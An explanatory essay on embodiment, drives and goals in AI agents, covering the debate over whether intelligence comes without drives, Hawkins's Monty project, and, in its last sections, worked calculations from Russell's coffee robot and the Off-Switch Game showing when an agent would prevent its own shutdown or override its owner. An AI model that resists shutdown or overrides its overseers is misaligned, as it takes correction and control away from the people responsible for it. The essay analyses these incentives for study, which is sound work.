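# Embodiment, built-in drives and the safety of AI agents

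## What is meant by a body, a drive and a goal

In artificial intelligence, embodiment means having a body. The word covers several different things, from a program that learns by trying out actions to a machine made of steel, and researchers disagree about how any of them affects safety. An AI agent is, roughly, a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them. Some researchers hold that such an agent is safe so long as it lacks the drives that evolution gave animals. Others hold that an agent with a body is easier to understand and to stop. Critics of both views include people who expect self-preservation to emerge in machines whether or not anyone builds it in, and people who think that drives originate in a body that has to keep itself going.

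Suppose a household robot has been told to clear the table, and its owner sees that it is about to reach a half-finished jigsaw puzzle and tells it to stop. Would anything in the robot push against stopping? An evolutionary biologist might say no, because the robot has no ancestors that had to survive and so has no instinct to resist. An engineer might say it depends on how the robot's makers scored it during training, since a robot that earned points only for empty tables has learned nothing in favour of stopping. A philosopher of biology might ask whether the robot stands to lose anything at all. All three are talking about drives, but they mean different things by the word, so they could all be right.

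### Three senses of "body"

*What's that Thing Called Embodiment?* (Ziemke, 2003) lists six notions of embodiment in the research literature. Under the loosest, a system is embodied if it and its environment can disturb one another. A granite outcrop in Antarctica qualifies, because the wind pushes at the rock and the rock bends the wind. Nobody in the safety debate uses the word this loosely, but three narrower senses matter there.

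One meaning of embodiment is learning through sensing and acting, where an agent does something, observes what follows and changes its behaviour accordingly. Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) use the word this way in *A Call for Embodied AI*, and they accept that it then covers systems without limbs, such as a router in a telephone network, which senses traffic, redirects it and adapts to the result. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) uses a definition that covers simulated systems as well as physical and biological ones, provided that they sense and act in a continuing loop with their surroundings and keep an identity over time.

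In a more everyday sense, having a body means being a machine located in the physical world. Such a machine has weight, can knock over a glass, and has a plug that someone can reach. Being physical excludes software but, as Ziemke points out, not chairs and tables, so people who use this sense usually also require sensors and motors. A machine's physical layout can even replace some of its computation. Ziemke cites a small wheeled robot whose builders set its two microphones as far apart as a cricket's ears. The spacing alone reduced the processing the robot needed to respond to the right sound frequencies.

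The self-maintaining body is the strictest of the three, because it breaks down unless the agent acts to preserve it. A living cell takes in nutrients and uses them to make its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from everything else. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela named this self-production autopoiesis. A car, by contrast, has parts made in a factory, and running it does not replace them. Ziemke judged that only living things had self-maintaining bodies, but allowed that future machines made of self-repairing materials might have them too. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) defines a version of the idea that programmers can use. An agent is mortal if it can enter a terminal state, where its actions no longer have any effect, and nothing outside resets it. Simulated agents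 in ordinary training are not mortal in this sense, because engineers restart the simulation after each failure.

The table-clearing robot is a physical machine. It may have learned by acting, or its makers may have programmed every movement by hand. It doesn't maintain itself; a technician does that. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) rejects the common picture of embodied AI as a large model installed on a robot, arguing that embodiment depends on the closed loop of perceiving, thinking and acting. So a physical robot can fail to count as embodied under some researchers' definitions.

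### Agents, policies and rewards

"Agent" has no agreed definition either. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found that even the leading companies stress different properties. OpenAI stresses that the system accomplishes tasks independently, while Anthropic stresses that a language model directs its own process and use of tools. Christov-Moore and colleagues give a usable minimal definition, in which an agent has sensors, a policy (the rule that turns each observation into the next action) and actuators. In the household robot, these are a camera, a trained network and the motors of an arm.

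Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, find minimal definitions of an agent far too loose. They reserve the word for a system that distinguishes itself from its surroundings, is the source of its own activity, and regulates that activity by norms. On their view, a robot counts as one thing mainly because its parts stay together and an observer finds the whole useful, much as people group a desk, a lamp and a pen as a "workplace". Their objection matters to whether machines could ever care about anything, but a minimal definition is enough for most of the safety debate, since a system with sensors, a policy and motors can do damage whether or not it meets their criteria.

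Engineers can write a policy by hand, but often they train one by reinforcement learning. They begin with a reward function, a rule that scores the agent's behaviour or situation. For example, it might give one point for each plate in the sink and subtract ten for each one broken. The agent tries things, the rule scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to make actions that lead to high scores more likely. Training usually aims to increase a sum of rewards over time, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. This is difficult because a reward may come long after the actions that led to it. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), Yann LeCun explains that in chess and Go nobody knows until the end of a game whether a given move was good, and that reinforcement learning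 passes the result backwards so that each move gets its share of credit or blame.

Language models go through a simpler version of this, after a much longer stage in which they only learn to predict the next word of existing texts. The model writes many answers, people rate them, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they rated well.

### Three senses of "drive"

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019) that AI has no urge to take over. They used "drive" to mean a motive, such as hunger, fear or the will to dominate, that evolved in animals because it helped them survive and breed. The neuroscientist and entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins uses the idea in much the same way and places such motives in the evolutionarily old parts of the brain.

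The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses "drive" more broadly. In *Two Subsystems* (revised 2026), part of a series on AI modelled on the brain, he identifies innate drives with the components of the reward function, which ultimately make some things attractive or unpleasant in themselves. In this sense, hunger is a drive, and so is a line of code that gives a program points whenever a certain bank balance goes up, even though no animal has such a drive.

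In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo ties caring about survival to having a body whose parts depend on each other and on the outside world, and whose survival is not guaranteed. A drive in this sense is a stake in one's own continued existence, and neither ancestry nor a score is enough to provide it. A cell has this stake because it falls apart if it acts the wrong way, whereas a chatbot's machinery stays the same whatever it writes.

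"This machine has no drives" can therefore be true of a machine in one sense and false in another, as LeCun's own work shows. Three years after the article with Zador, he sketched a design for an autonomous machine, which Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes. One of its six modules computes a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed, and the agent acts to keep that cost low over the long run. Part of the module cannot be changed by training. This part registers such things as damage to the agent and wasted energy, and LeCun calls it the place where "basic behavioral drives and intrinsic motivations reside". His full paper, which Byrnes quotes in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, compares the cost to pain, pleasure and hunger. A machine built to this plan would have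 no evolved motives, but it would have reward terms, including one against damage to itself. It would still have no stake in existing as Di Paolo understands it, because that requires a body that the agent's own activity holds together, and a designer's penalty for damage does not provide one. LeCun's two positions are consistent, but a reader who heard only "AI has no drives" would badly misunderstand the design.

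### From drives to goals

A goal is an outcome that the agent plans towards. To plan, the agent must be able to predict what its actions will lead to. LeCun describes planning as choosing a target state and then using an internal model of the world to search for a sequence of actions that reaches it. A drive requires no prediction or planning; a newborn, for example, is hungry long before it can plan how to get food.

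Byrnes illustrates the difference with a person who wants to get out of debt. No gene refers to debt, so the person had to learn what it is, and the wish to be rid of it grows out of innate drives combined with a lot of learned knowledge. A learned goal like this need not match the drive behind it. For example, a robot rewarded for clean tables may end up aiming for tables that look clean to its camera, which is a different aim when a napkin hides a plate.

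Other goals are instrumental, meaning that the agent pursues them only because they help with something else. The robot opens the dishwasher because the plates go inside, and if the plates went elsewhere it would leave the door shut. The same behaviour can come from an instrumental goal or from one pursued for its own sake, so it is hard to tell the two apart by watching. Byrnes gives the example of curiosity. An untrained system probably needs a reward term for seeking out surprises, or it will never learn much. A knowledgeable system working on a better solar cell could seek new information just as eagerly without that term, because it has learned that information helps. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, told Quanta Magazine that a sufficiently intelligent agent would likewise derive the goal of survival from whatever goals people give it. Di Paolo's school denies that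 real self-preservation can be a derived goal.

### Specification, oversight, controllability and autonomy

Specification means stating what an agent should do, in code, rewards, examples or words, so that it does what the speaker meant. "Clear the table" is a poor specification if the table has a jigsaw on it that the speaker wants left there. The bank-balance reward is also poor, because it works only until the program is capable enough to discover that borrowing money raises the balance too.

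Oversight is people's ability to see what an agent is doing and to judge it in time. An owner standing in the kitchen has it, while an owner at the office with a log of ten thousand motor commands has very little. Controllability is the ability to correct, redirect or stop the agent. Either can exist without the other, since a person may watch a disaster without being able to prevent it, or have a working stop button and not know that it is time to press it. Lassiter and Bent cite a user study in which some participants could take over from an AI agent but misjudged when they needed to.

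"Autonomy" causes more confusion than any of these terms, because engineers and biologists use it for nearly unrelated properties. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines it as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without the user. Developers can set this separately from ability, so the same model can ask permission at every step or work unattended for a week. In the biological tradition, an autonomous system sets its own ends in the course of keeping itself in existence. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, explain that because an organism must keep itself going, its actions can succeed or fail by its own standard rather than a designer's. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy*, call the engineers' sense behavioural autonomy and the biologists' sense constitutive autonomy. They observe that researchers who use the behavioural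 sense tend to play down the difference between artificial and biological agents, while those who use the constitutive sense treat it as absolute. A robot that clears tables for a month without instructions has a high degree of behavioural autonomy but, as far as anyone can tell, no constitutive autonomy.

### Five test cases

| Case | Body | Drive | Goal that it plans towards |
|---|---|---|---|
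| Thermostat | Physical machine | None; the owner sets the temperature | None |
| Chess program that learned by playing | Learns by acting, on a simulated board | Reward term for winning | A won game |
| Language model | None, unless text and software tools count | Reward terms from human ratings; next-word prediction is a disputed case | Whatever the prompt asks for |
| Robot steered by a language model | Physical machine | As for the language model, plus any reward terms used to train its movements | A cleared table |
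| Bacterium | Physical and self-maintaining | Evolved motive; stake in its own existence | None |

Barandiaran and colleagues quote a well-known textbook definition of an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. A thermostat meets this definition, but it has no standard of its own. Rafiee and Sutton note that a controller of this type checks at each moment how far it is from a target that somebody else chose. This resembles homeostasis, in which a living body holds its temperature or energy near a set value, but a thermostat regulates the temperature of the room, so it loses nothing of its own if the boiler fails and the room freezes.

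The chess program can judge a move by what it led to twenty moves later, but the standard it uses comes from outside, from the rules of the game and the programmers' decision to reward winning. Christov-Moore and colleagues grant simulated learners a formal kind of embodiment, because what happens in their environment changes their policy. But the chess program's senses and repertoire of moves lie outside the game, so no position on the board can damage its ability to perceive.

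*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Lola S., 2024) takes the strict view that a language model is not an autonomous agent, because it is not the product of its own activity and does not generate its own norms or goals. The model can still take on a goal that someone gives it, and a robot it directs can plan a route from the table to the sink.

A bacterium has drives but no goals, which is nearly the reverse of a robot steered by a language model, which has a goal but, on the stricter definitions, no drives. The bacterium uses its own energy to swim towards food, and it dies if it stops feeding. Barandiaran and colleagues contrast this swimming with a cell bursting under osmotic pressure, which merely happens to the cell. Yet nothing suggests that the bacterium pictures an outcome and plans how to reach it.

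### Where the definitions strain

Several entries in the table depend on debatable choices. LeCun and Zador locate instincts in the nervous systems of even the simplest organisms. A bacterium has no nervous system, so calling its chemistry an evolved motive stretches their meaning. Commercial software is also a borderline case. Paolo and colleagues point out that people design the aims of social media recommendation systems, but those aims then come under something like evolutionary pressure, because a system's survival depends on how well it holds users' attention. This is a kind of selection, even though the systems don't reproduce.

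Next-word prediction is the hardest case to classify. Paolo and colleagues describe generating likely words as the language model's goal. If a drive is whatever rule shaped a system's behaviour, then next-word prediction is a drive, and it shaped most of the model's behaviour. It fits Byrnes's definition poorly, however, because a reward term makes some outcomes attractive, whereas prediction training scores the model's guess against a text that already exists, not for bringing anything about. The later stage of training with human ratings fits much better, because the score attaches to something the model produced. But the ratings normally stop when training stops. A person's hunger comes back every day, while a finished language model typically runs without any reward and keeps only the habits that past rewards left behind. The reward term is then part of the model's history, and whether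 those habits amount to pursuing anything is a separate question that only experiments on the model can settle.

Suppose that the household robot returns to its charger whenever its power runs low. If a programmer wrote that as a fixed rule, it is no more a drive than a thermostat's switch. If the makers penalised running flat during training, the behaviour reflects a reward term. If the robot works out for itself that it can't clear a table with no power, charging is an instrumental goal. It is unclear whether charging could also amount to a stake in existing. Rafiee and Sutton leave open whether self-maintenance in a machine would mean maintaining its battery, its hardware or its learned skills, and whether a software agent with tools could count as embodied. The idea of a terminal state doesn't settle the matter, because a robot with a flat battery can do nothing to help itself, as if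 it were dead, but its owner can still recharge it.

When a language model controls a robot, it is also unclear where the agent ends. The robot's arm may be in a kitchen while the model runs in a distant data centre and directs a dozen other arms. Unplugging the arm stops it but doesn't change the model's policy, so the model can go on directing the other arms in the same way.

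## The argument that intelligence comes without drives

LeCun, Zador and Hawkins think that the fear of a machine takeover confuses understanding the world with wanting something from it. Their case has the following steps:

1. Intelligence is the ability to model the world, and it is separable from motivation.
2. A machine will have no dangerous motives unless someone builds them in.
3. The people who build machines will supply safe goals and safeguards.

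Therefore, intelligent machines are not a threat of their own accord.

The phrase "of their own accord" matters because LeCun and Zador expect people to turn AI into weapons and deny only that machines would initiate harm themselves.

Premise 1, that intelligence and motivation are separable in principle, does not imply premise 2, because training could still give a machine motives that nobody intended. Premise 2 therefore has to be tested separately, by checking whether self-preservation appears in machines that nobody built to preserve themselves. Premise 3 depends on whether anyone can state a safe goal precisely enough for a machine to follow. Both depend on premise 1, because if intelligence came with its own motives, builders could not choose them. LeCun, Zador and Hawkins use "drives" here to mean evolved motives, while Byrnes, who accepts much of premise 1 but rejects the conclusion,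 uses it to mean reward terms. Some of the disagreement comes from this difference in meaning.

### Elephants, orangutans and the urge to dominate

In Scientific American, LeCun and Zador argue against a familiar film plot, in which a computer like HAL or Skynet becomes intelligent enough, puts its own survival above everything else and turns on the people around it. They think the plot seems natural because humans descend from often violent primates, among whom intelligence helped individuals gain social rank and reproduce. That history makes it easy to assume that intelligence always comes with a wish to dominate. LeCun and Zador compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal win a fight but don't make it want to fight. They argue that because AI systems have not gone through natural selection, their intelligence isn't tied to survival and can serve whatever goals people choose.

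LeCun and Zador then ask how the link between intelligence and dominance would look to a species with different ancestors. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, yet they live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance, though males sometimes fight over them. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. LeCun and Zador conclude that the urge to dominate is more closely tied to testosterone than to intelligence.

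The elephants are the better evidence, because males and females of one species presumably differ little in intelligence but a great deal in how much they want rank. Still, a female elephant who doesn't care about rank wants water, food and the safety of her calf. The comparison removes only one motive, so it cannot show that an animal or a machine could be intelligent and want nothing.

LeCun and Zador define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills "in pursuit of a goal", so on their account something has to supply the goal. Their version of premise 1 is that intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. Hawkins makes the bolder claim that the part of the brain responsible for intelligence has no goals of its own.

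The claim that intelligence can go with any goal is easier to defend, but it is less reassuring about safety than LeCun and Zador suggest, because "any goal" includes terrible ones. Byrnes agrees that intelligence and goals are separable, and finds this alarming. In *Two Subsystems* he argues that developers could give a brain-like AI drives unlike any animal's, and that we should expect dangerous drives unless people work to prevent them. Many people would like to give AI a drive to do whatever its human supervisor wants, but Byrnes says nobody knows how to implement one. If he is right, the horns comparison removes a reason to expect a machine to behave like an ape, without giving any reason to think it would be harmless.

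### The map that wants nothing

Hawkins sets out his version of the argument in *A Thousand Brains* (2021). He divides the brain into the neocortex and an "old brain", which people share with reptiles. The neocortex learns a model of the world, while the old brain produces hunger, fear and other drives.

Hawkins illustrates the division with an imagined conversation. The old brain is hungry, and the neocortex answers that it knows two places with food, one along a river and the other across a field where tigers live. The neocortex has no preference between them, but the old brain associates tigers with danger and releases hormones and other chemicals that stop the plan to cross the field. Hawkins compares the neocortex to a map, which can show how to reach a place but "has no motivations on its own".

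He accepts that machines need some goals, since construction robots sent to Mars would be useless if they sat idle all day. He argues that designers would have to add such goals deliberately, and that they would also add safeguards, just as carmakers fit automatic brakes that override the driver when there is an obstacle ahead.

Hawkins thinks a machine could pursue a harmful goal and not let anyone stop it only if two improbable conditions held at once. The machine would have to accept its first instruction and ignore all later ones, and he sees no reason why anyone would design it that way. It would also have to control enough of the world's communications, production and transport to defeat every attempt to stop it. To prevent such control, he recommends a precaution people already take with each other, never letting a single party control the whole internet or launch a nuclear missile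 alone.

These replies address premises 2 and 3, which both have well-known critics. In Stuart Russell's example, a coffee-fetching robot ignores later instructions although nobody designed it to. Byrnes asks what exactly a programmer should write in the component he calls the "Judge", which must approve or reject plans in place of the old brain.

The map is a good analogy for knowledge, because a hunter and a hungry child could both believe that tigers live in the field and act on that belief in opposite ways. It is a weaker analogy for learning, because a map is already finished. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 281*, Hawkins explains that every part of the neocortex appears to have a motor output, even the regions that first receive signals from the eyes. *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (2025) builds on the same idea and treats each small patch of neocortex as a system that both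 senses and moves. This makes the neocortex more like a surveyor than a map, so it needs some reason to explore one place before another.

### A learner built on this plan

Hawkins's colleagues are trying to build such a machine. In January 2025 Numenta, the company he co-founded, turned its Thousand Brains Project into an independent nonprofit led by the scientist Viviane Clay, with seven full-time employees and Hawkins as an adviser and board member. According to the Thousand Brains Project's *FAQ*, Hawkins and the Gates Foundation fund the work, and robotics is the most natural use for the technology.

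The team calls its software Monty, after the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle. Mountcastle noticed that the circuits of the neocortex look much the same whether they deal with sight, touch or language, and proposed that the whole neocortex consists of copies of one basic unit, the cortical column. A human brain has roughly 150,000 columns, each about the size of a grain of rice. Monty's version of a column is a program called a learning module. It receives information from a sensor that covers only a small patch of an object, and records which features are at which locations on the object. When Monty encounters an object again, it uses each new sensor reading as evidence for or against the objects it has already learned.

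The project's white paper, *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024), explains what determines Monty's movements. Some follow innate policies, simple rules the programmers wrote in advance. Others begin with a goal state, a description of how things should be. For example, Monty may have touched a smooth curved surface that could belong to a mug or a soup can. The learning module compares its models of the two objects, finds that they differ at the mug's handle, and outputs a goal state in which the sensor is at that spot. The motor system turns this into a movement, and the next sensation shows which object it is. In a larger system, a learning module could also pass goal states to other modules, which would break them down into sub-goals.

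The white paper places an "innate requirement" at the top of the chain of goals. In 2025 xiaowenhao, a beginner on the project's forum, asked in *Does Monty Need a Motivation to Drive Model Learning?* what plays this part, given that Hawkins's theory assigns motivation to the old brain. Niels Leadholm, a researcher on the project, replied that an outside source such as a human programmer might set Monty's top-level goal. He also described a module that knows about coffee machines and receives the goal state "brewed coffee is in the machine" from another module, whose goal is to reduce the agent's mental fatigue. This was only an illustration, but it shows how easily a chain of goals leads back to something like a bodily need when nobody has said where else it should end.

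In *Is the Thousand Brains Project creating mechanisms akin to the prefrontal cortex?*, markellingsen, a writer on religion, worried that the system would lack a moral sense. Clay replied with Hawkins's analogy, saying this was like asking whether a map has ethics. Monty learns models, Clay said, and users decide what to do with them, as with a calculator. This answer is fair for a system that only provides models, but it fits less well once the system turns a goal into sub-goals and movements by itself, because the user has then chosen only the first goal.

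Monty is still a long way from that. Clay described a system that learned everyday objects such as cups and bowls by moving sensors over them, and could later recognise them and their orientation, but could not yet learn abstract concepts. In 2025 Leadholm said that passing goals down a hierarchy was still unfinished and that Monty could not model the movements of its own limbs. The Thousand Brains Project's review of early 2026, *2026/04* (2026), lists a working prototype that links Monty to the physics simulator MuJoCo, better models of objects composed of other objects, and progress on switching between movement policies.

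Monty gives premise 1 modest support, because it shows that a program can learn usable models of objects without evolved motives. Those objects are cups and bowls, though, and fears of an AI takeover concern much more capable machines. The FAQ also predicts diminishing returns from the approach behind language models within a few years. So far those models have kept improving quickly, and developers train them partly with rewards. The most capable machines of 2026 are therefore not the kind that Hawkins had in mind.

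### The dispute over old and new brains

Hawkins's biological case for separating intelligence from motivation rests on a history of the brain that specialists reject. In the 1960s and 1970s, Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan popularised the idea of a "triune brain", in which evolution placed an emotional layer on top of a reptilian one and then added the neocortex as the seat of intelligence. Hawkins describes two layers instead of three, but he still has evolution adding the neocortex on top of an older brain.

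Byrnes calls the triune theory "rubbish". He cites a 2019 paper by the neuroscientist Paul Cisek to argue that the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had precursors of all three layers. One of these was the pallium, part of which became the neocortex in mammals. Hawkins's example of an animal with complex behaviour and no proper neocortex is the crocodile, but crocodiles and birds also have a pallium. The neocortex also constantly exchanges signals with the thalamus, the basal ganglia and other regions that Hawkins counts as old, so a machine that copied only the neocortex would copy something that has never functioned by itself in any animal.

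This is a serious problem for the history, but premise 1 doesn't depend on it. The premise requires only that one part of the brain learns what the world is like and another determines what matters, whichever came first. Byrnes defends such a division, based on whether brain regions learn from scratch. His Learning Subsystem takes up more than 90% of the human brain and includes the cortex, the hippocampus, the amygdala and the cerebellum. Its output is useless at birth and improves with experience. The genome specifies the workings of the Steering Subsystem, which is mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem. This subsystem sends rewards and other training signals to the Learning Subsystem, and it can also trigger some actions directly. Byrnes thinks that both subsystems are older than the vertebrates, since fruit flies seem to have a counterpart of the Learning Subsystem.

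A mouse's escape from diving birds illustrates why an animal might need both built-in reactions and learned knowledge. A dark patch that grows larger overhead often means that a bird is diving, and the mouse has to run the first time it happens. The visual cortex can't provide the alarm, because it learns from scratch and the genome can't specify in advance which of its neurons will represent dark patches. The brainstem therefore has its own crude detector, wired directly to running away. A built-in reaction needs a fixed trigger, which learned knowledge can't supply because it has no fixed place in the brain. This engineering reason is a better argument for the division than the layered history.

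Byrnes also compares how much of the brain belongs to the telencephalon, a region that overlaps with most of the learning part. The share is 87% in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 77% in certain parrots, 51% in chickens, 45% in crocodiles and 22% in frogs. This fits his view that flexible behaviour requires a large learning part, though comparing six kinds of animal with very different bodies can't establish it. The parrots pose a problem for Hawkins's account, since their share is close to that of chimpanzees but they have no neocortex.

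It is harder to say how separate the two parts are in a working brain. The striatum, part of the basal ganglia, seems to help select thoughts as well as movements, partly according to expected reward. Byrnes accepts this and suggests that people think each thought partly because its expected reward is higher than that of the alternatives. He still maintains that the reward must come from outside the learning algorithm, because nothing in a blank algorithm could make friends good and lions bad rather than the reverse. In his simplified example, similar learning algorithms with different reward signals produce a squirrel that buries nuts and a person who seeks status.

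If so, designers can replace one set of drives with another and keep the same learner. That supports LeCun and Zador's version of premise 1, but not the idea that the learner would work as before without any drives.

Byrnes also cites high-functioning sociopaths, who seem to lack some of the usual social instincts, yet the ones he has known understood the world perfectly well. This evidence is anecdotal, and sociopaths, like the elephants, lack only some motives. It is also not reassuring, because it suggests that intelligence does not require the drives behind sympathy and guilt.

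### Whether a learner needs curiosity

Even if most animal drives are optional, an agent might need some drive to become intelligent. Byrnes's main candidate is curiosity, and he points to the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a player has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring any points. A program rewarded only for points tries moves at random, almost never scores, and so has nothing to learn from. Programs began to do well when researchers also rewarded them for reaching unfamiliar situations. In a simple version, the reward at each step is r + βn, where r is the points scored, n measures how new or surprising the situation is, and β sets how much novelty counts.

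Curiosity alone may not be enough. Byrnes imagines a curious machine that spends eternity studying Rule 110 and never takes an interest in the physical world. Rule 110 is a simple rule for rewriting rows of ones and zeros that keeps producing new patterns. Another machine might study the shapes of clouds and ignore people. Human babies seem to have some protection against this, because the brainstem directs their attention to faces and speech. Byrnes expects an AI would need something similar.

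Byrnes's own qualification makes this objection less damaging to premise 1. Curiosity and directed attention may be necessary only early in training, because a system that already knows a lot, like the one working on a solar cell, can seek out surprises as a means to an end. Its developers could then reduce β to zero, though he says only that this would "probably" work.

Language models learn a great deal about the world by predicting text, with no reward for curiosity, which makes them an apparent counterexample. But people had already selected much of what the models learn from by deciding what was worth writing about, much as a baby selects what it learns from by directing its attention. Byrnes has also argued that prediction alone will not teach a system to handle hard problems, because the system needs strategies, such as splitting a problem into parts and giving up on dead ends, that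 it learns by being rewarded when they work. Developers now train language models this way, rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems.

Monty avoids a curiosity reward in another way. Leadholm told the forum that, without any outside drive, a learning module's default "motivation" is to try to predict what it is sensing and, if it fails, to learn about it. For now, this means following fixed rules, such as one that moves the sensor systematically over an object. A fixed rule is not a drive in any usual sense, so Monty shows that a learner can explore without one. But its programmers could write that rule because they knew that everything worth learning was on the object's surface. A machine that had to learn about medicine or other people would need a much better rule for where to look next, and Monty's programmers have not yet had to write one.

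## Whether self-preservation appears without being built in

LeCun, Zador and Hawkins hold that a machine will have no dangerous motives unless someone builds them in. The best-known counterexample is a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, put it to LeCun and Zador in a 2019 Facebook discussion of their Scientific American article. The transcript is titled *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell called it "a simple mathematical observation" that if a person might switch the robot off on the way, and the robot can prevent that, its best plan includes doing so.

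### The coffee robot in numbers

Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 1, failing to deliver it is worth 0, and p is the probability that someone switches the robot off before delivery. Leaving the switch alone then has an expected value of 1 − p. Preventing the shutdown guarantees delivery, but the effort or delay reduces the value by c, leaving 1 − c. Prevention is better whenever p is greater than c.

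With a 5% chance of shutdown and a penalty of 0.01 for preventing it, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.95 and preventing the shutdown is worth 0.99, so the robot prevents it. If the penalty rose to 0.10, prevention would be worth only 0.90 and the robot would leave the switch alone. Russell's version has no penalty, so the robot prevents the shutdown if there is any chance of one.

This calculation includes no term for survival. If a drive is something an agent pursues for its own sake, the robot has only one, the reward term for coffee, and staying switched on is an instrumental goal. The claim that dangerous motives have to be built in therefore holds for a survival drive but not for self-preservation in general. The robot would resist being switched off just as much whether self-preservation was a drive or an instrumental goal.

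The calculation assumes that the robot knows about the switch and can plan around it. A chess program has no representation of its own power supply, so its planning never takes p into account, however well it plays.

### The replies of 2019

LeCun answered that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no reason left to protect itself and its owner can turn it off. This is correct for a single errand, but the argument is weaker for work that never ends. Suppose the robot brings coffee every morning and values each day's coffee at 0.99 times the previous day's. The whole series is then worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + ... = 100 coffees. A 5% chance of permanent shutdown this morning lowers the expected total by 5 coffees, compared with 0.05 for a single errand, so the robot would give up to a hundred times as much to prevent it. Another participant, Elliot Olds, gave the example of an AI told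 to make as much money as possible in the stock market, which also has no natural end.

LeCun also thought that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards. If they subtract a penalty d whenever the robot interferes with its switch, it interferes only if p is greater than c + d. Since p can't exceed 1, a penalty of 1 removes the incentive for a single coffee. For the daily coffees, the penalty would have to be 100. Defining "interferes" is the hard part. A penalty for touching the switch doesn't cover staying out of the owner's reach, and Richard Mallah, who also took part, objected that there are too many such caveats to add one by one.

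LeCun and Russell drew opposite lessons from the same example. LeCun, who worked at Facebook, mentioned that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof that capable people do put the wrong objective into a powerful system, while LeCun took it as proof that they correct the objective when bad effects appear. The example supports both of them, because Facebook's software could not resist the correction, and they disagreed about whether a more capable system would.

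Zador objected to a different part of Russell's story, in which the robot disables the human. He doubted that this would often be the best plan, since people retaliate and could build robots to protect themselves. He argued that a robot powerful enough not to worry about retaliation would have countless other options, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to avoid. The inequality supports Russell here, because c is the least the robot must give up to prevent shutdown. Zador gives good reasons to think that the robot would give up a lot by using violence, but c is still small if any other method works with little loss, and a peaceful method would leave the robot's owner with just as little control.

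LeCun's last objection was that instrumental goals are much weaker than hardwired ones. He asked why, if they weren't, orangutans don't try to dominate each other. Orangutans are weak evidence, because an animal that lives alone may have little to gain from dominance, and then dominance was never an instrumental goal for it. In the coffee model, the strength of the instrumental goal equals p times the value of whatever the robot would lose, so it is tiny for one coffee at low risk and large for a lifetime of coffees. LeCun is right, though, that an instrumental goal disappears when it stops being useful, whereas hunger returns whether or not eating serves any plan.

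He also proposed other defences, including physically attacking the machine and building a second AI solely to stop the first. These defences affect whether people would win a conflict with a machine, but they don't change the machine's incentive. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, said the disagreement was about acceptable risk. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem of misaligned objectives, but that Russell was not.

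### A robot that is unsure what its owner wants

Russell's remedy is to stop giving machines fixed objectives. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, describes a robot that tries to do what its owner wants but isn't sure what that is. The robot is considering an action, such as clearing away a jigsaw puzzle. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the owner to allow the action or press the off switch.

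Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +1 to the owner with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Its options are then worth:

- 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2 if it acts immediately;
- 0 if it switches itself off;
- 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 if it waits, because the owner knows which case is real and stops only the harmful action.

Waiting beats the next best option by 0.4. In general, its advantage is the smaller of the expected benefit the robot would miss by switching itself off (here 0.6) and the expected harm it would do by acting without asking (here 0.4). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, if the owner chooses rationally, waiting is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could do either good or harm. This robot keeps its off switch working because a press would give it useful information.

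The result depends on the owner's judgement. If the owner makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 0.6 − e, which beats acting only while e is below 0.4. A more confident robot tolerates less error. If it is 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 0.9 and waiting is worth 0.95 − e, so an owner who errs more than 5% of the time is not worth consulting. A robot that is completely certain will override any owner who ever makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that overriding a person is sometimes right, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But a robot that is confident and mistaken would also override a competent adult.

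The result can fail in other ways. If the robot treats a press of the switch as a random event, it learns nothing from the press and gains nothing by waiting. If it has another way to learn what the owner wants, it may do better to disable the switch, find out and then decide. Designers also can't solve the problem by making the robot extremely unsure of what the owner wants, because it would then be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot has to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) states a further assumption, that the human knows the value of the action and the robot doesn't. This is reasonable for jigsaws, but less so for a plan too complicated for the owner to follow.

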